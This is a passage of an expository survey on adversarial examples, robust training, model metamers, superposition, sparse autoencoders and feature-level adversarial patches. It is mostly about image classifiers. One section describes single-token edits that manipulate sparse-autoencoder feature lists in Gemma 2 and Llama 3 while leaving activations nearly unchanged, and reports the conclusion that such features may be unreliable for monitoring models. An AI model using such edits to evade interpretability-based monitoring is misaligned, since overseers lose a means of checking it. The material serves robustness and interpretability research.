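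In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks this way, with seven steps of inner search and ε = 3. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by less than 1% of the brightness range. This training reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | Nine animal groups, unaltered | Nine animal groups, attacked |
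|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Robust | 57.9% | 35.2% | 92.4% | 81.9% |

They then inverted both kinds of network with no image prior and practically no limit on how much the image could change. For the standard network, the result usually looked like the starting image. For the robust network, it resembled the target, whether the search began from noise or from a photograph. This held even for random patterns and for objects not in the training data.

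Robust training might have produced this contrast trivially, by making R change very little near any image. To check, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph and recorded how close it came to the target's latent vector. The search came close within a short distance in the standard network, but in the robust network it needed a distance much larger than the 3 covered in training. Even the robust network's partial matches under a tight limit showed some of the target's visible features. The effect of robust training therefore extends well beyond the small neighbourhoods that training covers.

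The two networks' dreams showed the same contrast. Each dream was made by maximising a single entry of R for 200 steps, with no penalty, random shifts or generator. In the standard network, many results resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. Random shifts and rotations improved dreams from a standard VGG16, another convolutional network, but these dreams remained much harder to recognise than the robust network's. In the robust network, a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images. For two randomly chosen units, the test photographs that activated the unit most also showed its pattern. When the optimisation started from a photograph and stopped as soon as the chosen unit exceeded all others, it added stripes or red limbs to the animal in the photograph.

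Engstrom and colleagues judged these images by eye. Their results show that robust training changes what the two searches return, but do not show whether the noise from the standard network was meaningless.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of it is not. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

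E[y·f(x)] > 0

so that it predicts the label on average. It is robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change to every image:

E[min over d of y·f(x + d)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

Suppose a measurement of ear shape averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint pattern of fine stripes averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71, so training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ear shape over the stripes. If an attacker can shift either measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of ear shape falls to 0.57, but that of the stripes falls to −0.71, which means they indicate the wrong animal.

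Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether real photographs contain such features. In their first experiment, they replaced every training photograph with an inversion of it. Each search started from another photograph chosen at random, and the inversion kept the label of the photograph it replaced. They made one set of inversions with a robust network and one with a standard network, then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way.

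| Training images | Training | Accuracy on real test photographs | Accuracy under attack (length 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | standard | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original photographs | robust | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Inversions from a robust network | standard | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Inversions from a standard network | standard | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The third row shows that a network can acquire considerable robustness from its data, without attacks during training. The last row is more relevant to interpreting inversions. To a person, an inversion from the standard network usually looks like the starting photograph with the wrong label, yet a new network trained on these images classified real photographs almost as well as one trained on the originals. An inversion that looks like a failure can therefore contain a lot of information about its target. The results held when the new network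 had a different architecture, so the images were not just storing the first network's weights.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it a new class, then labeled it with that class. The changes averaged about 1% of the brightness range per pixel value. A network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when the new class was always the next one in the list. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

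The version with the next class is the stricter test. Every image that looks like a dog there is labelled "frog", so a network could fit the training set by recognising dogs, but it would then call real dogs frogs. On real photographs, the new network predicted the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the faint changes than on the visible animal. When the researchers made the changes with a robust network instead, the result reversed: the new network predicted the true class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time.

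The changes could teach a network the true classes only if they contained patterns that also predict the class in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore conclude that adversarial examples can arise from useful features of the data and need not result from quirks of one network. This also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images were fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

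### What an image prior can hide

Ilyas and colleagues infer that a prior that makes a dream look more natural may hide features that a standard network uses. The example of the ears and stripes shows how much it can hide. If both measurements follow normal distributions and vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. The ears get a weight of 1/1 = 1 and the stripes 0.1/0.01 = 10. In a dream of fixed length, the two measurements are proportional to their weights, so the stripes account for 100/101, or 99%, of its squared length. A prior strong enough to suppress fine stripes removes that 99% and leaves only the ears.

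Both dreams are misleading, because the classifier relies equally on ears and stripes. In a typical dog photograph, the ears add 1 × 1 = 1 to the score and the stripes add 10 × 0.1 = 1. In the earlier three-pixel example, a heavy penalty on the third pixel removed something that never varies in natural images, but a similar penalty here removes half of the evidence.

Robust training changes the classifier instead. For this kind of problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that it replaces each variance σ² with

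σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4)

where c grows with the strength of the attacks in training. At c = 0.1, the variances 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.137. The weights become 0.84 for the ears and 0.73 for the stripes, whose share of the dream drops from 99% to 43%. The dream is easier to recognise because the network really does depend less on the stripes. Smoothing the standard network's dream could produce a similar picture, but that network's weight on the stripes would still be 10.

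### Objections and replies

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing about real photographs. These are bugs in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues had rejected, because they depend on quirks of one classifier rather than on patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist alongside useful non-robust features, but reply that the useful features are enough to keep standard networks vulnerable. They add that Nakkiran's results fit their account of why attacks transfer, since the examples that did not transfer also contained nothing to learn. Because both kinds of adversarial example exist, the noise in a dream may be a useful feature or may be meaningless.

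In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh showed that the small changes made toward random target classes may also slightly alter robust features, so part of the 63.3% accuracy could come from those features. He found that this leakage accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. It cannot explain the 43.7%, because in that version the robust features point to the wrong class.

His other objection is that the definition of a useful non-robust feature is too broad. Adding a fragile but meaningless pattern to a measurement of ear shape gives a feature that meets the definition, even though only the ear shape predicts anything. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but point out that such features could not have produced their results. An attack would change only the meaningless pattern, and a network trained on that pattern would fail on real photographs. Their experiments therefore support a stronger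 claim than their definition expresses.

People may not be entirely blind to these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that standard networks entangle robust and non-robust features. If so, an image prior could not cleanly remove one kind and leave the other. The cause of adversarial examples is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to networks storing more features than they have dimensions.

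### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call an image a model metamer if it produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image does. They made metamers for many layers by inversion from noise, without an image prior. They also measured whether people could recognise the results, which Engstrom and colleagues did not.

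A network's metamers can look like noise even if the network is not vulnerable to adversarial examples. An adversarial example shows that the network responds to a difference people do not notice, whereas an unrecognisable metamer shows that it ignores a difference obvious to people. Robust training penalises only the first kind of mismatch, so it was not guaranteed to affect the second.

The search ran for 24,000 steps per image. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original image and its activations matched the original's more closely than the activations of random pairs of images matched each other. Around 20 people per experiment then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair".

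People could recognise metamers from the early layers of ten standard networks, but recognition fell towards chance at the last layers. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as accurately as the originals. Training without labels made little difference at the late layers, as did training on images with altered textures to make networks rely more on shape. Results were similar for two networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

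Robust training made the metamers of image networks significantly more recognisable in every variant tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But metamers from the last layers were still much harder to recognise than natural images, so robust training closed only part of the gap, though Engstrom and colleagues' pictures might suggest it closed all of it. The test may also understate the remaining gap, because people choosing from only 16 categories can often pick the right one for a badly distorted image.

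Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, though robust training helped more. The penalised images tended to match the original activations less well, so some of the improvement came from loosening the match.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 robustly trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one designed to avoid errors when shrinking an image had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. Robust training makes metamers more recognisable, but apparently not because it makes networks resistant to attacks.

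Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 but did better with those from robust versions. How well other networks recognised a set of metamers also closely predicted how well people did. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the mismatch with people comes from each network ignoring differences between images that other networks respond to, and that robust training removes some of these peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with metamers that match the activations of several networks at once. These could look natural, while metamers from the late layers of single networks remained unrecognisable.

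### Whether a robust dream explains a standard network

Generating a dream from a robustly trained network requires no image prior because robust training has already built a restriction into the weights. The dream is therefore good evidence about that network, but only indirect evidence about a standard network of the same design. The two networks have different weights, so units in the same position need not correspond.

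Robust and standard networks share many features. A standard network trained on inversions from a robust one classified 85.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so the features in those inversions are useful to both. Some standard networks also recognised metamers from robust networks better than metamers from standard networks. If stripes appear in a robust network's dreams, it is reasonable to guess that a standard network trained on the same photographs also represents stripes somewhere.

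The standard network may rely just as much on features that the robust dream leaves out. When the visible animal and the faint changes pointed to different classes, an ordinarily trained network more often predicted the class indicated by the faint changes. The experiment probably exaggerates their importance, because the attack had strengthened them in every training image, but it shows that they are not irrelevant. To learn what a standard network uses, a researcher still has to find the direction for stripes in that network and test it there.

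Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can be both understandable to people and faithful to the network only if developers build human priors into training, so that the deployed network is itself interpretable. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, doing this with robust training lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

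## A small autoencoder that stores more features than it has dimensions

Robust training lowers accuracy, and superposition may explain why. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature changes the readings of others. If adversarial examples exploit this interference, a network may have to store fewer features to become robust. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in an autoencoder small enough to analyse in full.

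### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers called features. Each stands for some property of a real input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The autoencoder squeezes the n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the latent direction that stores feature i. The decoder reads the feature back by taking the dot product Wᵢ·h, adding a bias bᵢ and applying the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by the feature's importance. Researchers chose the features in this model, so they can look up each direction in W, whereas in a real network they have to guess what the features are.

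### Why rare features can share a dimension

If a model has two equally important features to store and only one dimension, it can use W = (1, 0), which stores the first feature exactly and ignores the second, for which it can only output the average value. With W = (1, −1), it stores the two in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, and both outputs are correct. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong.

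Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p, sharing without a bias gives an average squared error of p²/3, while ignoring the second feature gives p/3 − p²/4. When both features are always active, sharing is worse, at 0.333 against 0.083. When each is active 10% of the time, sharing is about nine times better, at 0.003 against 0.031. The errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57%.

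The ReLU is essential. Without it, the output for the second feature would have been −0.8 in the first case. Elhage and colleagues describe the loss of a model without a ReLU as roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where I is importance and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the model stores more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap, which is called interference. In such a model, storing more than m features never pays. A ReLU removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active, and a negative bias can remove small amounts of positive interference too.

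A model with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance learned different arrangements depending on how sparse the features were. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger models also produced triangles and tetrahedra, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

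In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, the dot product is 0.31 for neighbouring features and −0.81 for the others. Some different inputs therefore produce the same latent vector. If features 1 and 3, which lie on either side of feature 2, are both fully active, they produce the same latent vector as feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. The decoder then outputs feature 2 even though it is absent from the input. Sparse features rarely coincide in this way, so the mistake has little effect on the average error.

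### Why a single unit responds to unrelated things

The pentagon model has two units, which are the entries of h. If feature 1 points along the first axis, the first unit responds to it at full strength and to features 2 and 5 at 0.31. These three features need not be related. If one were fur and the others wheels and windows, the unit would resemble the one in InceptionV1 whose dreams showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated features polysemantic.

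The choice of axes in this model is arbitrary, since rotating the latent space and the weights together leaves every output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that the axes were no longer arbitrary. They trained this version with ten features and five units. When features were active at least half the time, each unit stored a single feature. When they were active 5% to 8% of the time, the model stored eight features and every unit was polysemantic. At 4% or below, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of units. These are the best solutions out of 1,000 trained models at each setting, although typical solutions were often similar.

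A unit can respond to several things even if every feature in the network has one clear meaning, because the network has fewer dimensions than features. Examining the unit more closely won't remove this mixture.

### How interference helps an attacker

Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is a weighted sum of all the input features, in which feature j has the weight Wᵢ·Wⱼ. If the directions are perpendicular, the weights are 1 for the feature itself and 0 for the others. An attacker can then change the readout only by changing the feature. If n directions of length 1 are evenly spaced in a plane, the weights are the cosines of the angles between them, and for three or more features their squares add up to n/2. An input change of length 1 can therefore move the readout by

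√(n/2)

which is 1.22 for three features and 1.58 for five, compared with 1 for perpendicular features.

For the pentagon, the change that raises the readout of feature 1 most is (0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51, 0.20). Only 40% of its squared length goes into feature 1, and the other 60% goes into four unrelated features. The change would therefore look meaningless to anyone who knew only that it targeted feature 1.

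Part of this attack relies on negative feature values, which never occur in the data. If every feature starts at 0 and cannot go negative, the attacker can use only feature 1 and its two neighbours, and the effect falls from 1.58 to 1.09. Suppressing a feature that is already active is easier. The attacker lowers it, switches on the two features opposite it, and moves the readout by 1.52 without leaving the permitted range. Even then, the data would rarely contain this combination of active features.

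Elhage and colleagues measured the effect in trained models by changing inputs by 10% of the average input's length. Gradient searches for attacks often failed on very sparse inputs, because a ReLU that outputs zero passes back no gradient. The team instead used the weights to calculate the best attack on each readout, then kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension.

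Much of this agreement follows from the algebra. In the evenly spaced case, the squared movement of a readout is n/2, which is also the number of features per dimension. The measurement confirms that trained toy models behave as their weights predict, but it is weak evidence about other networks. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

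### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Using the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they tested whether changing the amount of superposition changes robustness to adversarial examples, and whether changing robustness changes the amount of superposition.

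Gorton and Lewis first varied how often features were active, from always to 10% of the time, across 30 models. This changed the amount of superposition, and models with more of it were more vulnerable to a gradient attack. The exception was a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity is an intervention, but it also changes the inputs used to test the attack. They think this should make sparse models look more robust, if anything, because fewer ReLUs let a gradient through.

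Then they trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This reduced the number of features per dimension at the same sparsity. In the two models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried the same thing and needed attacks 80% as long as the input to remove superposition completely. Many of the robustly trained models were also more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

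Gorton and Lewis could run only the second kind of test on a real network. They took ResNet-18 classifiers trained against attacks of different strengths and fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activations of each. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer features is easier to describe. *Feature Purification* (2020) had reported a related result, that images could be rebuilt from fewer components when the features came from robustly trained networks rather than ordinary ones.

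This experiment changes robustness and measures a proxy for superposition, so it can't show that superposition made the original networks vulnerable. The theory of non-robust features predicts much the same outcome. If robust training makes a network drop fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a side effect.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a strong multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. Interference would produce such an increase, because the attacker has to disturb many features to reach one. But the autoencoder was trained only on ordinary activations, so it may need more features to describe any unusual vector.

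### Interference between the classes of a classifier

A classifier's last layer offers a more direct test, because it has a known direction for each class. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) begins with an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network has to pass this evidence through m dimensions. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after every attack and count only attacks that fooled the network without changing that answer.

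When m equalled k, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The following table shows the network's accuracy under attack as the number of classes per dimension increases.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Compression is one cause of vulnerability in this task. Adding classes also makes the task harder, but this can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with only eight classes in two dimensions.

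Stevinson and colleagues also show that the best attack from class a to class b is proportional to Eᵀ(w_b − w_a), where E is the encoder's matrix and w_a and w_b are the class directions. The attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. This agreement is little evidence about superposition, because the formula is the gradient Jᵀv from the first section, with v = w_b − w_a, and a gradient search should find it in any linear network, whether or not its features interfere.

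Their result on how attacks transfer between networks is more informative. They trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting weights and varied which classes tended to be active together. When the classes were active independently, each network arranged them differently, and attacks made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When the correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred. Changing the correlations in the data thus changed both the arrangements and the transfer rate. This gives a possible reason why separately trained image networks share adversarial examples.

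They then inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For every class not directly involved in an attack, they correlated the change in its score with the change predicted from the overlap between class directions. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table lists these correlations, the average overlap (the absolute cosine between class directions), and the effect of attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255.

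| Width of the layer | Overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The high correlation for narrow layers shows that class geometry shapes an attack's side effects. When ten class directions lie in a plane, pushing towards one class almost inevitably moves the others. The correlation doesn't show that these side effects make the attack easier, and the last column suggests that in this network they mostly don't. Widening the layer cut the overlap to a fifth but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points.

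Stevinson and colleagues argue from the same figures that a shortage of capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. This reading is fair, but the figures are also evidence that interference in the last layer is not the main cause. The experiment did not alter the earlier layers, so interference there could still be responsible. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

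A network may also compress its representations without a narrow layer. In an ordinary transformer, increasing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Interference or non-robust features?

Either mechanism can make a network vulnerable without the other. In the earlier example of ears and stripes, each measurement had its own weight and nothing interfered, but the classifier was vulnerable because the stripes were fragile. In the pentagon, the features are independent, so none helps predict another, and all the vulnerability beyond what perpendicular features would have comes from interference.

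The two accounts are harder to separate in trained networks, because the readout of a feature in superposition also counts as a feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The readout mixes a useful signal with fragile contributions from unrelated features, which is the kind of case Goh objected to.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain why a network trained only on relabelled adversarial images could recognise real photographs. They suggest that the adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the pentagon, however, 60% of the attack goes into the other four features, which do not predict feature 1 in natural data. A new network trained on the attacks could learn something that holds in natural data only from the other 40%, the small rise in feature 1 itself. Interference can explain why an attack changes so many other features, but the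 network can recognise real photographs only if it learns a pattern that predicts the class in them. The account of Ilyas and colleagues still explains that result better.

Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between networks that arrange their features differently would distinguish the two explanations. If adversarial examples come from interference, they should rarely transfer between two such networks, even if both learned from the same photographs. If they come from patterns in the photographs, they should transfer despite the different arrangements. Suitable networks can be made by starting from a transformer already trained on millions of images. When Stevinson and colleagues did this, the order of the class directions in the narrow layer varied randomly between runs.

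A second test would reduce interference throughout a network while keeping its data and accuracy the same. The network should become more robust if interference causes adversarial examples, but its robustness should change little if non-robust features cause them, since the fragile patterns would be as useful as before. Researchers don't yet have a way to reduce interference alone in a large network. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay works well for changing the degree of superposition in toy models, but in an image classifier it would also change much else.

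Existing experiments with sparse representations are similar to this test but don't settle it. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, placed a fixed projection in front of a classifier and found that the classifier was more robust when each component of the projection used only a few pixels. Their proof for linear classifiers depends on the length of the weights as seen from the input, which is 1.58 in the pentagon. That length can shrink because features interfere less or because the classifier no longer uses fragile pixels. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that attacks transferred less well to language models when a sparser autoencoder rewrote the models' activations, but this rewriting also discards information that an attack may need.

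### Recovering the directions with sparse autoencoders

If a layer is in superposition, its units are the wrong directions to study, and the right ones are unknown. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find them. It takes the activations h of a trained network and computes

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z has many more entries than h, but the function φ sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few entries of z active. Each column of W_dec is a candidate direction for a feature, and the matching entry of z is the SAE's estimate of how strongly that feature is present.

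A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the toy model, which squeezed many sparse features into a few dimensions. Suppose a researcher sees only the pentagon model's latent vectors. Since usually at most one feature is active, most nonzero vectors lie along five rays from the centre. An SAE with five entries can describe each of these vectors with a single active entry if its columns point along the rays. A method that looks only for perpendicular axes would return two directions, at least one of which would be a mixture of features.

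Sparsity is an assumption about how the network combined its features, and it can be wrong. When features 1 and 3 are both fully active, they produce the same latent vector h as feature 2 alone. Sparsity favors the description with one active feature, so the SAE reports feature 2. No method that uses only h could do better, because the network maps both cases to the same h.

The result also depends on choices made in training. *SALVE* trained ten autoencoders on the same network with different random seeds, and each learned a distinct set of directions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on two image encoders by altering labelled attributes of the input, and found that SAE features could match the altered attributes less well when the dictionary was larger. An SAE's directions are therefore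 hypotheses about the network and need the same controls as units, including the random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues introduced.

### Small input changes and the list of active features

Researchers usually interpret an input by listing its active sparse autoencoder features, so it matters how stable the list is. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked this list in language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. An attack could replace one token (a word or piece of a word) or add one at the end. The goal was to change the list as much as possible, to make it resemble the list for an unrelated text, or to switch a single chosen feature on or off.

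Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two texts by listing the k most active features for each and calculating the proportion that appeared in both lists. In targeted attacks, the paired texts started with an overlap of less than 30% in most models. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap. Such changes could manipulate the SAE features in most of their scenarios without notably affecting the language model's own activations. They conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless researchers make the features more stable.

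If the model's activations barely move, the sensitivity must come mostly from the SAE. Its many directions overlap, so a small movement of h shifts many readouts, and some of them will be close to the threshold. If a feature switches on at 0.30, a shift from 0.29 to 0.31 adds it to the list of active features, though little has changed. The codes of discrete image tokenizers are sensitive in the same way. A changed list is therefore more serious when strongly active features appear or vanish than when weak ones swap places.

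The changes to the text were also larger than those to images. The texts had between 5 and 30 tokens, so one token could be a fifth of the text, and replacing a word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly. If that assumption is wrong for a given edit, the SAE features should change, but the model's activations would probably change too.

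## Adversarial examples made of recognisable features

Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial changes can contain patterns that predict an object's class, but when magnified, these changes usually look like noise or a faint texture. People who can't describe a pattern can't look for it in other photographs or predict which ones the network will get wrong. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) therefore searched for adversarial examples that people can describe.

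### Searching inside an image generator

An attack that sets each pixel separately can easily produce fine noise. Casper and colleagues instead changed the activations in a layer of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs. BigGAN turns the altered activations into a picture, so the change appears as an object, a colour or a texture. Nguyen and colleagues had used a generator in much the same way to make dreams, but the picture in Casper and colleagues' attack has to change how a classifier labels another photograph.

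In the version that worked best, the generator produces a square patch that covers a sixteenth of the photograph. The search solves

min over δ of E[ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

where δ is the change to BigGAN's activations. A is the photograph x with the patch at position l, after a random transformation t such as a rotation or a blur. L measures how far the classifier C is from answering with the target class y, and R penalises noisy patches. E averages over many photographs, transformations and positions, so the patch can't depend on the details of one photograph, as Szegedy and colleagues' changes could.

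If the target class is "fly", the search could succeed by drawing a fly, which would reveal no mistake. R can therefore include three more terms, which favour patches that look realistic, resemble one particular class and do not resemble the target class. The resemblance terms use robustly trained classifiers, because these led to patches that were easier to interpret. A patch can still partly resemble its target. One with the target "pufferfish" looked like a crane but had something of a pufferfish's colours and patterning.

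The patches rely on more than a small likeness of the target. When the researchers shrank ordinary photographs of the target class to patch size, the classifier gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%. The patches also work without exact pixel values. The researchers printed the best ten of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, and the classifier still gave the target class an average probability of 31%.

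### Testing a description with a natural photograph

Casper and colleagues optimised patches on photographs of bees to find out what makes a ResNet-50 mistake a bee for a fly. They set "fly" as the target and left out the disguise terms. The patches showed coloured circles, whereas a patch optimised pixel by pixel showed only fine patterns. They guessed that the network mistakes a bee next to colourful balls for a fly. A traffic light also has coloured circles, so they pasted a photograph of one into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confident that the image showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly.

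The optimised patch alone could not establish this, because it may contain a hidden pattern as well as the circles. Suppose the patch raises the score for "fly" by 6. The circles might contribute 5 and a faint pattern 1, or the circles 1 and the pattern 5, and the patch would look the same in both cases. The photograph of the traffic light is unlikely to contain the faint pattern, because no search had adjusted it to suit the network. The photograph would therefore raise the score by about 5 in the first case and about 1 in the second. The test could also show that the researcher's description is wrong, since someone has to choose the object based on that description.

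The cause of the mistake is still somewhat uncertain after pasting, because a traffic light has a dark casing as well as coloured circles, and it covers part of the photograph. Pasting in objects of the same size without circles would help to separate these explanations. The researchers also tried up to ten natural images for most pairs of classes, and they display results only from the six photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted object worked best. The examples therefore show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. They also don't identify the latent direction that responds to the circles, because they show only the network's answer.

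Class dreams would probably not have suggested the traffic light. Casper and colleagues generated dreams of both classes and found little in the "fly" dreams that resembled one. In another successful test, a blue object made an Indian elephant look like an African one to the network, but the dreams of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants. A dream shows what raises one class's score, while the attack has to raise that score above another class's. Suppose wings add 5 to the scores of both "bee" and "fly", and coloured circles add 3 to "fly" alone. Wings will then be more prominent than circles in the dream of a fly, but adding wings to a photograph of a bee will not help "fly" overtake "bee", because both scores rise equally. Adding the circles raises "fly" by 3 relative to "bee". Activation atlases for pairs of classes had already used this difference between two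 classes' scores, but they do not optimise a feature for photographs of a chosen class.

### Automating the search for natural patches

In the first tests, a person had to look at the patches and think of an object. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) introduced SNAFUE, a program that does this step by comparing latent vectors. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. The program makes ten synthetic patches and computes their latent vectors in the classifier's penultimate layer. It compares these with the latent vectors of 265,457 natural images and picks the 300 best matches, excluding any that the classifier associates with the target class. It then pastes each of these images into photographs and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

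SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier pasting attacks on ImageNet classifiers known to its developers, and most of these patches resembled the objects people had chosen in those attacks. The developers then ran it on a ResNet-18, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. SNAFUE returned 50,000 natural patches showing unrelated objects, and 6.9% of them changed the network's answer to the target class on at least half of the photographs. Patches cut from photographs of the target class and screened in the same way did so 10.4% of the time. This comparison doesn't measure how much the matching of latent vectors contributed, which would require screening 300 natural images picked at random.

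Pasting was much less effective between unrelated classes. In 100 attacks meant to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs, whereas the synthetic patches usually did. Either the synthetic patches worked partly through something that natural images lack, or SNAFUE failed to find the right images.

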